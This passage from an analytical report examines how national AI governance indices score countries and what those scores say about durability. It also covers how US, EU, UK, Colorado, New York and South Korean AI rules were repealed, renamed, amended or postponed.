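A single indicator has little effect on a country's total score. "Safety and security", which includes the reliability of AI systems and their resistance to misuse, is one of four policy indicators in the trust and safety dimension. Its weight is 0.6 × 1/5 × 1/4, or 3%, so a government that went from having nothing on the subject to a perfect score on this indicator would raise its total by three points. The other policy indicators weigh 3% or 4% each.

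### What a binding law is worth

Each policy indicator has a maximum of 22 raw points, 16 for policy documents and 6 for government initiatives:

indicator score = 100 × (document points + initiative points) / 22

Fenmark, an invented country, has one document on safety and security, which applies to all sectors and to both the state and companies. The government consulted outside groups before adopting it. The document covers three quarters of the topics on the researchers' checklist and half of the provisions for putting it into practice, such as a responsible body and monitoring. The government also runs one related initiative.

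| | Binding law | Non-binding policy | Guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of document | 12 | 10 | 7 |
| Applies to all sectors | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Consultation | 1 | 1 | – |
| Provisions for putting it into practice | 0.5 | 0.5 | – |
| Topics covered | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| One initiative | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total out of 22 | 17.25 | 15.25 | 10.75 |
| Indicator score | 78 | 69 | 49 |

Researchers do not collect information on consultation or implementation for guidelines, so guidelines get no points for either. Even the best guideline gets only 9 of the 16 document points.

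The binding law scores two raw points more than the non-binding policy, one for being a law and one for being binding (a binding policy would get 11 points for its type). Binding force alone therefore adds 4.5 points to the indicator and 0.14 to Fenmark's total. If Fenmark replaced non-binding policies with binding laws on all 17 subjects, its total would rise by 5.5 points.

A second initiative would also add two raw points, as much as turning the non-binding policy into a binding law. The formula counts up to three initiatives per document, whatever they are. An independent regulator adds the same two points as a training workshop, although only the regulator might constrain anyone after the current government leaves office.

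The formula can also lower a country's score when the country adopts another document. Researchers can record two documents for each subject, and the index averages their points. If Fenmark published a guideline to accompany its law and researchers recorded both, the indicator would fall from 78 to 64, then rise again if Fenmark withdrew the guideline. A second document has the opposite effect when a law applies only to the state or only to companies. Such a law gets half its points if it is the only document, but full points once there is a second.

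### General governance scores inside the index

The enabling conditions include several of the indices discussed in earlier sections.

| Indicator | Source | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of law | Worldwide Governance Indicators | 3% |
| Labour rights | World Justice Project | 3% |
| Egalitarian democracy | V-Dem | 2% |
| Civil society accountability | V-Dem | 2% |
| Access to public information | World Justice Project | 2% |

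These sources overlap, because the World Bank already uses World Justice Project ratings in its own rule of law indicator.

A swing in one of these indices changes the AI score only slightly. If the US score for egalitarian democracy fell by 0.18, as its liberal democracy score did in 2025, and the countries in the index ranged from 0.05 to 0.85, the indicator would fall by 22.5 points. The US total would fall by less than half a point, too little to change the country's rank. The 2026 edition uses V-Dem's 2025 release, so events in 2025 should first affect the third edition.

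General conditions matter much more in comparisons between countries, because all 15 indicators together make up 30% of the score.

| | AI policy | Civil society | Enabling conditions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 51.2 | 26.9 | 41.8 | 45.9 |
| New Zealand | 29.9 | 25.1 | 84.5 | 45.8 |
| Kosovo | 0 | 3.1 | 60.9 | 18.6 |

Nigeria and New Zealand have almost the same total, but Nigeria has done far more on AI policy. New Zealand gets more than half of its points from general enabling conditions, which would hardly change if it repealed all its AI policies. Kosovo has no AI policy points, yet it ranks above 32 countries. Seven of its 15 enabling conditions had no data, and the index normally fills such gaps with the average of similar countries. Much of Kosovo's score is therefore estimated and doesn't measure AI governance.

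There is a case for including these conditions, since an AI law offers more protection where courts are independent. But the formula adds points for courts to points for AI laws, so a country with independent courts gains points even if it has no AI law for them to enforce. Some of the conditions also have little to do with enforcement. One is the share of electricity from low-carbon sources, which has the same weight as safety and security. When the index's statisticians left out one indicator at a time, removing this one changed the ranking most.

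The enabling conditions also have the problem of moving scales, because the lowest and highest values in each edition set the ends of the scale. Four of the five civil society indicators similarly depend on the highest value observed. Together, indicators with moving scales make up 38% of the total score. The policy indicators avoid the problem because their scale always runs from 0 to 22 raw points.

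### The penalty for harmful uses by governments

Researchers also looked for public evidence that governments had used AI in ways that threaten human rights or democracy. The seven categories include mass biometric surveillance, social scoring and the use of AI weapons. A country loses 4% of its score for evidence in one category, 7% for two, 9% for three and 10% for four or more. Researchers found at least one case in 35 countries, and more than half involved mass biometric surveillance.

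The Netherlands had the highest score before the penalty, 77.2, but the full 10% reduction lowered it to 69.5 and fifth place. Myanmar, which was under military rule, lost only 4%. Journalists and campaigners can investigate the Dutch government far more easily than Myanmar's, so the penalty may partly reflect how open a country is. Adams and colleagues acknowledge this risk and point out that researchers found cases in many kinds of country. This shows that such evidence can be collected, but not that it is equally complete everywhere.

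The penalty also does not vary with scale. A facial recognition trial in one city and a nationwide system each count as one case of mass surveillance. Adams and colleagues accept that a government responsible for serious violations can still score fairly well. Because the evidence must come from the study period, a government that stops a harmful practice could recover the lost points in the next edition, even if no rule prevents it from starting again.

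### Scores and evidence of implementation

The average score is about 35 out of 100. Norway comes first with 75.3 and South Sudan last with 4.0. Developed economies average 55 and developing economies 27.

The average country has an adopted document on 42% of the 17 policy subjects, and 31 countries have none. Coverage is lowest on subjects where the rules would bind governments: 26% of countries have a document on fair and accountable public procurement of AI, and 18% have one that requires the government to disclose the algorithms it uses.

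Researchers found evidence of implementation in 55% of cases where a country has an active document on a subject. The figure is 66% in developed economies and 45% in developing ones. It covers only publicly available evidence, so it may be too low for governments that publish little. But the standard is also low, since one related activity is enough.

The types of activity are a better guide than the 55% to whether the policies will last. Among the 104 countries with an active document, 70 had run training courses or workshops. Fewer than 30 had an independent oversight body, 22 had a system for monitoring and evaluation, and 23 had standards or certification. Adams and colleagues write that training is short-term and no substitute for "durable governance institutions". Their scoring formula does not make this distinction, so readers who care about it need the list of activities as well as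 the score.

### How far the ranks depend on method

The index's statisticians recalculated the ranking in 47 ways to see how much it depended on their choices. Forty-two versions combined one of seven normalisation methods, one of three sets of weights, and either an arithmetic or a geometric mean. The other five compared countries by rank or in pairs. For each country, the statisticians published a rank interval, the range of places it occupied under different methods.

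| | Published rank | Rank interval |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 1–1 |
| Switzerland | 19 | 7–19 |
| United States | 27 | 21–33 |
| China | 42 | 40–72 |
| South Africa | 77 | 48–79 |

The intervals for the United States and China do not overlap, so the methodological choices behind them hardly affect which country ranks higher. China's exact rank is much less certain. It ranks 42nd, but the other reasonable methods used to calculate its interval put it at most two places higher and up to 30 places lower.

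South Africa's interval is wide because it scores only 10.8 for AI policy but 43.7 for civil society and 62.7 for enabling conditions. Its total is 29.7 with the published weights and would be 39.1 with equal weights. Someone who thinks civil society and general institutions matter as much as AI policy documents would rank South Africa far higher.

The published intervals are based on only 15 of the 47 versions, and they leave out each country's best and worst rank among those 15. All 15 use the arithmetic mean. Even across these similar versions, about a third of countries moved by more than ten places.

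The statisticians left out the geometric mean because it changed the ranking most, especially for countries with many zeros. This is a weak reason to exclude it from a robustness test. The arithmetic mean allows good general conditions to make up for missing AI policy, and some readers will reject that assumption. To handle zeros, the statisticians added 50 to each pillar score before taking the geometric mean, then subtracted 50 from the result. Applied to the three pillar scores above, this method leaves Nigeria at 45.6 but lowers New Zealand to 42.9 and Kosovo to 13.9.

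Rank intervals also differ from the World Bank's margins of error because they show only the effect of choices about method. All 47 rankings use the same evidence, so if a researcher overlooked a law or misread a policy, the mistake would be in every one. Norway's interval of 1–1 means that it comes first under all the methods counted, but its score could still contain errors.

### Comparing the two editions

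Georgia scored 17.83 in the first edition and ranked 60th of 138, according to IDFI's *Global Index on Responsible AI and Georgia’s Results*. In the second edition, its score rose to 32.43, but its rank fell to 69th of 135.

Neither movement can be interpreted by itself because the method changed too much between editions. The first edition had three dimensions and 19 subject areas. It used general conditions to scale the other scores up or down, whereas the second adds them as a separate pillar. The first edition looked mainly at whether a document existed and how enforceable it was, and recorded only one government action per subject. The publisher has not rescored the first edition with the new formula, so Adams and colleagues do not compare total scores.

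For the 130 countries in both editions, the Global Index on Responsible AI compares simpler facts instead. Its researchers matched 14 of the current indicators to first-edition indicators on the same subject and reclassified the old evidence where the definition had changed. They then checked whether each country had a document, what type it was, whether it was binding, and whether there was at least one initiative. This is close to what Morck and Shou proposed for Doing Business, a stable core that later changes of method do not affect.

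On this basis, the average number of subjects a policy document covered rose from 2.5 to 4.7 in developing economies and from 8.2 to 11.1 in developed ones. Most of the growth in developing economies came from non-binding documents.

The comparison also found 76 new cases of binding coverage, where a case is one subject in one country. The European Union's AI Act and other EU rules account for 51 of them, across 21 member states and ten subjects. A new government in Slovakia or Portugal cannot repeal an EU regulation, so these rules should survive national elections better than ordinary national laws. But the EU could weaken them in all 21 countries by amending one act, which would lower many scores at once. Because the 51 cases don't reflect separate national decisions, the other 25 are a better guide to how many binding rules governments adopted independently.

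### Rules repealed during the study period

A government document may be in force for only part of the two-year study period. Drafts count if the government was still working on them during the period. Neither the 2026 report nor the scoring formula includes a rule for documents that a government adopted and then repealed, though the publisher's separate handbook for researchers may contain one.

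The choice can affect scores. President Trump rescinded the Biden administration's October 2023 executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *United States of America*. That was nearly 15 months into the 23-month study period. The order would earn full points if a document counts when it was in force at any time in the period, but none if it must be in force at the end.

Suppose the order was the only US document on safety and security and earned the same document points as Fenmark's law. Removing it would lower the US score by 1.9 points after the penalty and move the country from 27th to 31st. The effect would be several times larger if the order were also the only US document on other subjects.

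The third edition will cover October 2025 to September 2027. If any time in force is enough to earn points, a rule repealed in January 2025 would keep its points until that edition comes out, more than two and a half years later. Recording the repeal date separately would solve the problem and give readers direct evidence on how long AI rules last.

### What the score records about durability

None of the 38 indicators asks whether a rule is likely to survive. Some parts of the score bear on the question indirectly.

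| Part of the score | Largest effect on the total, in points | Bearing on durability |
|---|---|---|
| Government initiatives | 16.4 | Little, because a workshop counts as much as a regulator |
| Civil society engagement | 10 | Some, because outside groups can resist a repeal |
| Breadth of sectors and topics | 5.5 | None |
| Binding law instead of non-binding policy | 5.5 | Some, because a law is usually harder to repeal |
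| Rule of law | 3 | Some, because courts can make a government obey its own rules |
| Provisions for a responsible body, plan, budget and monitoring | 2.7 | Some, because a body with its own staff and money can defend a rule |
| Consultation | 2.7 | Some, if it produced wider support |

Provisions for implementing a document may be the best sign of a lasting arrangement, but they are among the items with the least weight in the score. Of these provisions, researchers record only the responsible body and monitoring for laws, so a law with no budget can get full marks. A provision for a regulator also doesn't mean that the government has set one up.

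The civil society indicators are less informative than their 10% weight suggests. Four of the five count independent groups' initiatives and the subjects those initiatives cover. The fifth, which makes up 2% of the total score, measures whether the government lets such groups take part in AI policy. It is more useful because it covers mechanisms that already operate as well as those on paper. A group with a seat on an oversight body is better placed to resist a repeal than one that has published a report.

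The category "binding" also combines rules that differ greatly in how easily a government can undo them. Supreme Decree 115-2025-PCM gives Peru binding coverage on 13 subjects, the most of any developing economy. The decree appeared in the official gazette on 9 September 2025, three weeks before the study period ended. It earned points for binding force immediately, just as a law that several governments had kept in force would. A president acting alone cannot repeal the earlier law that the decree implements. But a future government could rewrite the decree without a vote in Congress, and the decree contains most of the detailed obligations that earned Peru its points.

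## The AGILE Index and other national AI rankings: why the same country ranks differently

Several national AI rankings put the United States and China near the top but disagree about which comes first and how other countries rank. Research institutes in Beijing produced three of these: *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2024* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2024), its 2025 edition (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) and *Global Index for AI Safety* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025). Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2025) compiled the latest *Government AI Readiness Index* for Oxford Insights, a British consultancy. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai produced the newest ranking, the *Global AI Governance Index* (2026).

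| Index | Countries ranked | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGILE Index, 2024 | 14 | 1 | 2 |
| AGILE Index, 2025 | 40 | 2 | 1 |
| Global Index for AI Safety, 2025 | 40 | 1 | 3 |
| Government AI Readiness Index, 2025 | 195 | 1 | 8 |
| Fudan index, 2026 | 40 | 1 | 2 |

The World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (2025) points out that some AI indices emphasise innovation and investment while others assess ethics, governance or skills. The Global Index on Responsible AI mainly rewards policies, whereas the AGILE, Oxford and Fudan indices also count the strength of a country's AI industry, which helps the United States and China.

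### What the AGILE Index counts

The principle behind the AGILE Index is that "the level of governance should match the level of development". Too little governance lets AI harm society, and too much holds back innovation. The first edition scored 14 countries on 39 indicators, and the second scored 40 countries on 43.

| Pillar | Dimensions | Examples of indicators |
|---|---|---|
| AI development level | 3 | Patents, data centres, private investment |
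| Governance environment | 2 | Reported AI incidents, general quality of government |
| Governance instruments | 7 | AI strategy, principles, laws, a responsible body |
| Governance effectiveness | 5 | Public trust in AI, share of women among AI researchers |

The AGILE Index team takes most figures from databases and surveys, and looks up laws and strategies itself. It averages the indicators in each dimension, then the dimensions in each pillar, then the four pillars.

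This formula does not test the principle that governance should match development. A hypothetical country that scores 90 for development and 30 for instruments would get the same total as one that scores 60 for each, if their other two pillars were equal, although only the second country's governance matches its development. Zeng and colleagues name countries where governance lags behind development, such as Ireland, Israel and New Zealand, but the score does not penalise the mismatch.

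Averaging at each level also gives indicators very unequal weights, because an indicator that is alone in its dimension gets that dimension's full weight.

| Indicator | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| Number of reported AI incidents (fewer is better) | 12.5% |
| National AI principles | 3.6% |
| A body responsible for AI governance | 3.6% |
| Comprehensive AI law | 1.2% |

A set of voluntary principles therefore counts for three times as much as a comprehensive law, and the incident count for ten times as much. The incident count comes from databases that rely heavily on news reports. The United States accounted for 27% of the incidents recorded in 2024. Some of that share reflects how much AI Americans build and use, but a country with many journalists will also have more of its incidents recorded. The Fudan index also counts incidents, but they make up only 4.2% of its total score.

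The AGILE Index's effectiveness pillar counts public optimism about AI, papers on AI governance and older people's use of the internet, among other things, so it has little to do with whether rules work. For example, a country's score would rise if its public trusted unsafe products. In the 2024 edition, China and India came first and second on this pillar.

### Why China overtook the United States

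In the 2024 edition of the AGILE Index, the United States scored 72.3 and China 68.5, but a year later China was ahead. Zeng and colleagues attribute the change mainly to looser US policy on AI legislation, citing the repeal of the Biden administration's executive order on AI.

Under the 2025 formula, the repeal can explain only a small part of the change. A country gets 100 points on the relevant indicator for a comprehensive law, which may be an executive order, 50 for a published draft and 0 for neither. Falling from 100 to 50 lowers the total score by 0.6 points, and falling to 0 lowers it by 1.2. Losing every point for AI legislation would lower the total by only 3.6, less than the US lead of 3.8 the year before. The repeal may not have lowered the US score at all, because the methodology annex still uses the United States as an example of a country that gets 100.

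The rest of the change may be real, since China's AI industry was growing quickly, or it may come from the method. For many indicators, the team uses the formula

score = 25 × (x − μ) / σ + 50

where x is the country's raw value and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the countries in the index. Adding 26 countries therefore changed the scores of the original 14. If the mean fell from 60 to 50 and the standard deviation rose from 20 to 25, a country with an unchanged raw value of 80 would go from 75 points to 80. The team also cuts off scores at 100, so a country already at the limit gains nothing from a larger lead.

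The 2025 edition also added indicators of public trust in AI and expectations of it. In the underlying surveys, Chinese respondents are among the more positive and Americans are among the more cautious. Zeng and colleagues compare the two years' ranks but do not report 2024 scores recalculated with the new countries and indicators.

The AGILE Index attributes China's rise to policies that were "more consistent and stable". None of its 43 indicators measures consistency or stability, so it would give a five-year-old law and a month-old decree the same points.

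### Measuring capability or sharing it

The Fudan index has 37 indicators in four equally weighted dimensions: capability, responsibility, inclusion and sustainability. It combines data from public databases, including the governance score from Oxford's index, so the two rankings are not fully independent.

The United States scores 77.5 and China 71.4. Most of this 6.1-point lead comes from capability, which covers computing power, algorithms and data. The US capability score is 95.9, so its average on the other three dimensions is 71.4. China's capability score is slightly below its responsibility score of 78.0, so its average on the other three is at least 69.2. Without capability, the US lead would shrink to 2.2 points or less.

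The choice of indicators also helps China, which ranks first on 12 of the 37, including open-weight AI models (which anyone can download), loans for digital infrastructure in developing countries and renewable power capacity. The Fudan center says openly that its framework closely matches China's own proposals for global AI governance. It argues that existing indices reflect the outlook of rich countries, which tend to judge by capability because they have more of it. It is right that other indices leave things out, but a country can build wind farms and lend abroad without placing any limit on its AI companies.

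Favouritism towards the publisher's own country does not fully explain the rankings. The Fudan index and the 2024 AGILE Index, both produced in China, put the United States first, and the AGILE team's AI safety ranking puts China third.

### The same team's ranking of AI safety

The Global Index for AI Safety has six pillars, including national institutions, laws and technical frameworks, research, and participation in international meetings. It leaves out investment and data centres. The same institutes score this index and the 2024 AGILE Index, so comparing the two shows how much a country's rank depends on what an index sets out to measure.

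| | AGILE Index 2024, rank of 14 | Global Index for AI Safety 2025, rank of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 1 |
| China | 2 | 3 |
| Singapore | 3 | 6 |
| Canada | 4 | 7 |
| Germany | 5 | 9 |
| United Kingdom | 6 | 2 |
| Japan | 7 | 5 |
| France | 8 | 8 |

The United Kingdom gained most because it had set up an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and had taken part in nearly all the international meetings and statements that the index counts. Germany had no such institute. The index lists nine countries with a national AI safety institution, and eight of them hold the top eight places.

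The ninth is Argentina, in 13th place. Its institution is an AI unit for security that the government announced among new tools against cybercrime, which is different work from testing whether advanced AI models are safe. Argentina had joined none of the ten international activities and had no AI safety law or framework on the index's list, so the unit probably accounts for much of its score.

*Global Index for AI Safety* counts broad laws, including a US cybersecurity bill from 2015, and acknowledges that few of the laws it lists target AI safety specifically. In the pillar for existential risks, every government scored zero, so the only points came from grades that another index had given to AI companies. Google DeepMind's D counted for the United Kingdom and Zhipu AI's F for China. The United Kingdom's total was 1.9 points higher than China's, so a company's grade may have helped decide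 which country came second.

International participation is a running count of past signatures and meetings. A government that later stopped cooperating would keep its points.

### Tiers with written conditions

The team does not appear to have published an AGILE Index for 2026. But in November its leader, Zeng Yi, co-led the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. It assesses 24 countries on 22 indicators and presents the results as tiers, not a ranking.

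Each indicator has five tiers, from S at the top to D, and each tier has written conditions. To reach tier A for incident reporting, a country needs an official reporting channel, a legal duty to report and published evidence that the authorities have handled an incident since 2024. Because the conditions are fixed, a country's tier does not depend on how other countries perform. Many of the conditions also require evidence that a rule has been used, which the AGILE Index seldom requires.

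Results are weaker where the conditions require action. Sixteen of the 24 countries reach tier S or A for setting standards, six for incident reporting and five for control over the deployment of AI systems. For deployment, the top two tiers require an authority to have suspended, withdrawn or restricted a system since 2024. This keeps unenforced rules from earning a high score, but it also means that a country with strict rules and no dangerous systems to withdraw cannot score above B.

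The World Internet Conference describes tiers S and A as "relatively stable arrangements", but its conditions for those tiers do not include stability. A country can reach tier A on the indicator for laws with a bill before its legislature and one open investigation into an AI product, even though the legislature could reject the bill the following week.

### Oxford's new question and Kazakhstan's rise

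Before 2025, Oxford Insights measured how ready governments were to use AI in public services. According to *Data Critique*, a page hosted by UCLA, the 2024 index had 40 indicators in three equally weighted pillars: government, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure. The 2025 edition measures how far a government can "harness AI to benefit the public", including in schools, hospitals and private companies. It has 69 indicators in six pillars: policy capacity, governance, AI infrastructure, public sector adoption, development and diffusion, and resilience.

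Kazakhstan rose from 76th to 60th in the first ranking to use the new method. The country's AI ministry highlighted the result as a climb of 16 places, according to The Diplomatic Insight's *Kazakhstan Emerges as Central Asia’s Leader in AI Readiness*. Digital Watch's *Kazakhstan climbs global AI readiness ranking* attributes the rise to stronger policies, digital infrastructure and wider use of AI in government.

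Some of this improvement may be real, but the two ranks measure different things, because the rank of 76th comes from the previous edition, which used 40 indicators and a narrower concept. Finding out how many of the 16 places Kazakhstan gained through its own reforms would require recalculating the 2024 ranking with the new method. The news was also based on the December 2025 version of the report, which Oxford Insights replaced in January 2026. Hankins, Fuentes Nettel and colleagues (2023) state in *Government AI Readiness Index 2023* that Oxford Insights corrected that report in the same way two weeks after publication.

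China rose by almost as much, from 23rd to 8th. Iida and colleagues attribute this to growing evidence about Chinese AI, and believe that China would rank higher still if the information were complete. They find China hard to assess from outside because its government discloses little about its projects and its technology companies operate largely apart from Western platforms. If they are right, part of China's rise corrects an earlier underestimate and is weak evidence of change in 2025.

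Oxford Insights also has a possible conflict of interest because, as its chief executive writes in the report, it has supported many governments in their work on AI. The World Bank was in a similar position when it sold advice on improving Doing Business scores. But working with governments is not in itself evidence that anyone altered a score.

### International commitments and democratic values

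The OECD (2026) introduced the OECD.AI Index in February to measure national AI capabilities and progress on the OECD's recommendation on AI. It combines indicators from the OECD's policy observatory with new ones. The index is new, so it has no past scores to recalculate, but it combines two things that can move in opposite directions, since a government could drop its commitments while its AI industry grew.

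The Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025) assesses whether AI policies respect democratic values and leaves out industry. The center, an American research and advocacy group, has published the index every year since 2021 and sorts countries into tiers. The first edition covered 30 countries with 12 metrics, and the next reviewed those ratings and added 20 countries. The 2025 edition covers 80 countries in almost 1,500 pages, with contributions from more than 1,000 participants in the center's policy clinics.

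Zeng and colleagues note that the center has since added a metric on the Council of Europe's AI treaty, which can change a country's result even if its policies stay the same.

The United States ranks much lower under this concept. Whitford (2026), in *States help buoy US's ranking in global AI policy index*, reports that the country came in the middle of an annual index of democratic AI policy, apparently the one from the center (CAIDP), and that state laws may have kept it from falling further. In slides on its 2026 index, the CAIDP accuses the Trump administration of effectively abandoning international commitments on AI.

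The AGILE Index excludes state laws from its indicator for comprehensive legislation. It therefore reflects a president's repeal of a federal order but gives no credit on that indicator for state laws, which a president cannot repeal alone. Those state laws may matter more than the order did to a reader who wants to know which American AI rules will outlast an administration.

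## National AI rules that were repealed, renamed or postponed

State laws do not always outlast federal orders. President Biden's executive order on AI was in force for 448 days before his successor revoked it. Colorado's legislature passed an AI law in 2024 and the governor signed it, but the state repealed it before it applied.

### What the 2023 order required

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Its strictest part, printed in the Federal Register (2023), told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing powerful AI models that could also be dangerous. The companies had to report:

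- their training plans, and how they protected the training process from attack
- who held a model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs) and how they kept them secure
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous behaviour, such as help with biological weapons.

Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the duty covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and capacity. The order did not prohibit a company from releasing a model that had done badly in its tests.

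An executive order instructs federal agencies, and it can bind companies only through powers that Congress has already granted. This one relied on the Defense Production Act for the reports and on a law on economic emergencies for planned rules on foreign customers of US cloud providers.

President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it among 78 orders and memoranda that he revoked with one signature. The revocation did not automatically cancel what agencies had done under the order. Trump told two advisers to review those actions and rescind, replace or amend them where appropriate. The revocation also did not change the underlying statutes, so a later president could issue a similar order as long as Congress keeps them in force.

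The threshold of 10²⁶ operations survived too. California and New York both use it in their own AI laws.

### Voluntary access in place of mandatory reports

In June 2026 Trump signed an AI order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Some of its tasks resemble those in Biden's order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but Trump's order focuses on security against cyberattacks.

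| | 2023 order | 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' participation | Mandatory | Voluntary |
| What the government gets | Reports, including test results | Access to the model for up to 30 days before trusted partners get it |
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations | Those above a classified threshold for cyber capabilities |
| Main risks | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, influence operations, self-replication | Cyberattacks |

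A company that takes part gives the government more than the 2023 order required, because officials can test the model themselves. But companies can decline, and the later order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. In practice, they may feel less free to decline, because the administration has separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service.

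Outsiders can check very little of this. The National Security Agency decides which models are covered, and the Federation of American Scientists objects in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the agency's director both sets the standard and judges models against it. The White House finalised the voluntary framework in August (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026) but had still not published it in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

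### The US institute and its two new names

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023, inside its standards agency, NIST. No statute created it. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release.

In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented this as a break with excessive regulation, but the core work hardly changed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The center still tested models for cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons risks. Its mandate did shift towards serving industry and national competition. It became companies' main government contact for AI testing, and its agreements are now also meant to inform officials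 about the international AI race.

In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which raised the number of major developers taking part from two to five. The two earlier participants, Anthropic and OpenAI, had renegotiated their agreements to fit the new administration's priorities. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Anthropic continued to take part even though it was in a legal dispute with the government, which had labelled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons.

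Pre-release testing is the best example here of an informal practice that lasted. It continued through a change of president, the revocation of the main federal order on AI and a serious quarrel with one of the companies. The government and the companies probably both gain from it, since officials see new capabilities early and companies get expert testing without a licensing system.

In April 2026 the administration removed the institute's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, reportedly because of his ties to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST took over as acting director, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). By October the institute had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The administration was then planning to have three of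 the institute's senior officials report to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

In November, the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the center had a budget of $10 million a year and had stopped publishing its research. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress its findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more money. An indicator that records only whether a country has an AI safety institute would have shown no change.

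In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill to write the center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A statute could make the center harder to abolish, but a president who can choose its director and reporting line can still change what it does.

The United Kingdom's institute has been steadier, although it too was created without legislation. A Conservative government founded it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Labour kept it after winning power in 2024 and renamed it the AI Security Institute. Its budget is about eight times that of the American center, and Microsoft signed a testing agreement with it in May 2026, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*.

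### The EU moves its deadlines

The European Union's AI Act, which no national government can repeal, entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages over several years. The most demanding duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's high-risk duties. The resulting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The first of those duties would otherwise have applied six days later.

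| | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The amendment withdrew no duty already in force, according to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, and it added two bans. One covers AI that generates sexual images of people without their consent. The law firm Steptoe confirms that the earlier bans and the duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, still apply.

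Whether the EU AI Act has survived these changes depends on which effects one considers. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding and complains that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only buy time. Critics on the other side argue that a delay can have permanent effects. Soares (2026) explains in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that the Act does not apply retroactively. A hiring system put on the market before December 2027 may therefore stay outside the high-risk rules indefinitely unless someone substantially changes it. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by the end of 2030.

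These views are compatible because the text of the high-risk rules has survived largely intact, but the rules may not cover products released during the 16 extra months. Soares also quotes a member of the European Parliament who fears that companies will rush their riskiest systems to market before the deadline.

### Colorado's repeal and New York's amendments

Colorado's 2024 law covered AI used in important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. When Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024, he publicly asked the legislature to revisit it, an early sign that the law had weak support.

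Colorado's AI law was due to take effect in February 2026. The legislature postponed it to June, according to Mondaq's *What To Know About Colorado’s Repeal And Replacement*. xAI then challenged it in court, and the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, as the law firm Pillsbury reports. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a law replacing it.

According to the National Law Review's *Colorado's New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026), the new law drops three central duties: a general duty of care, a risk management programme and impact assessments. From 1 January 2027, companies must instead tell people when an automated system will influence a consequential decision, and explain the system's role if the outcome goes against them. People can then ask for a human review. The new law is stricter in one respect, because it has no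 exemption for small businesses, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026).

California and New York regulate developers of the most capable models. California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and gives developers 15 days to report serious safety incidents.

New York's RAISE Act also changed before taking effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* lists lower penalties and a new oversight office among the agreed changes. The amended Act, which Hochul signed in March 2026, uses California's thresholds for the models and companies it covers but allows only 72 hours for reporting incidents, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. It also lowers the threshold for a catastrophe from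 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

In preparation for enforcing the RAISE Act, New York had opened a portal for developers by November 2026, and its attorney general had announced an AI enforcement unit, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so these arrangements are still untested.

Congress could still override state laws. Pillsbury describes a draft federal bill from June 2026 that would temporarily block some of them.

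### South Korea's statute without penalties

South Korea's parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, the same month it impeached President Yoon Suk Yeol. The Act survived his removal and the election of a president from the opposing party, and took effect on 22 January 2026.

South Korea's AI Act has so far constrained companies very little. The government promised a grace period of at least a year, in which it would neither investigate nor penalise companies, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. After that, the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and it applies only to companies that ignore an order to correct a violation. The Act's safety duties apply to models above a computing threshold, and when the Act took effect, the government believed no model in the world met the criteria.

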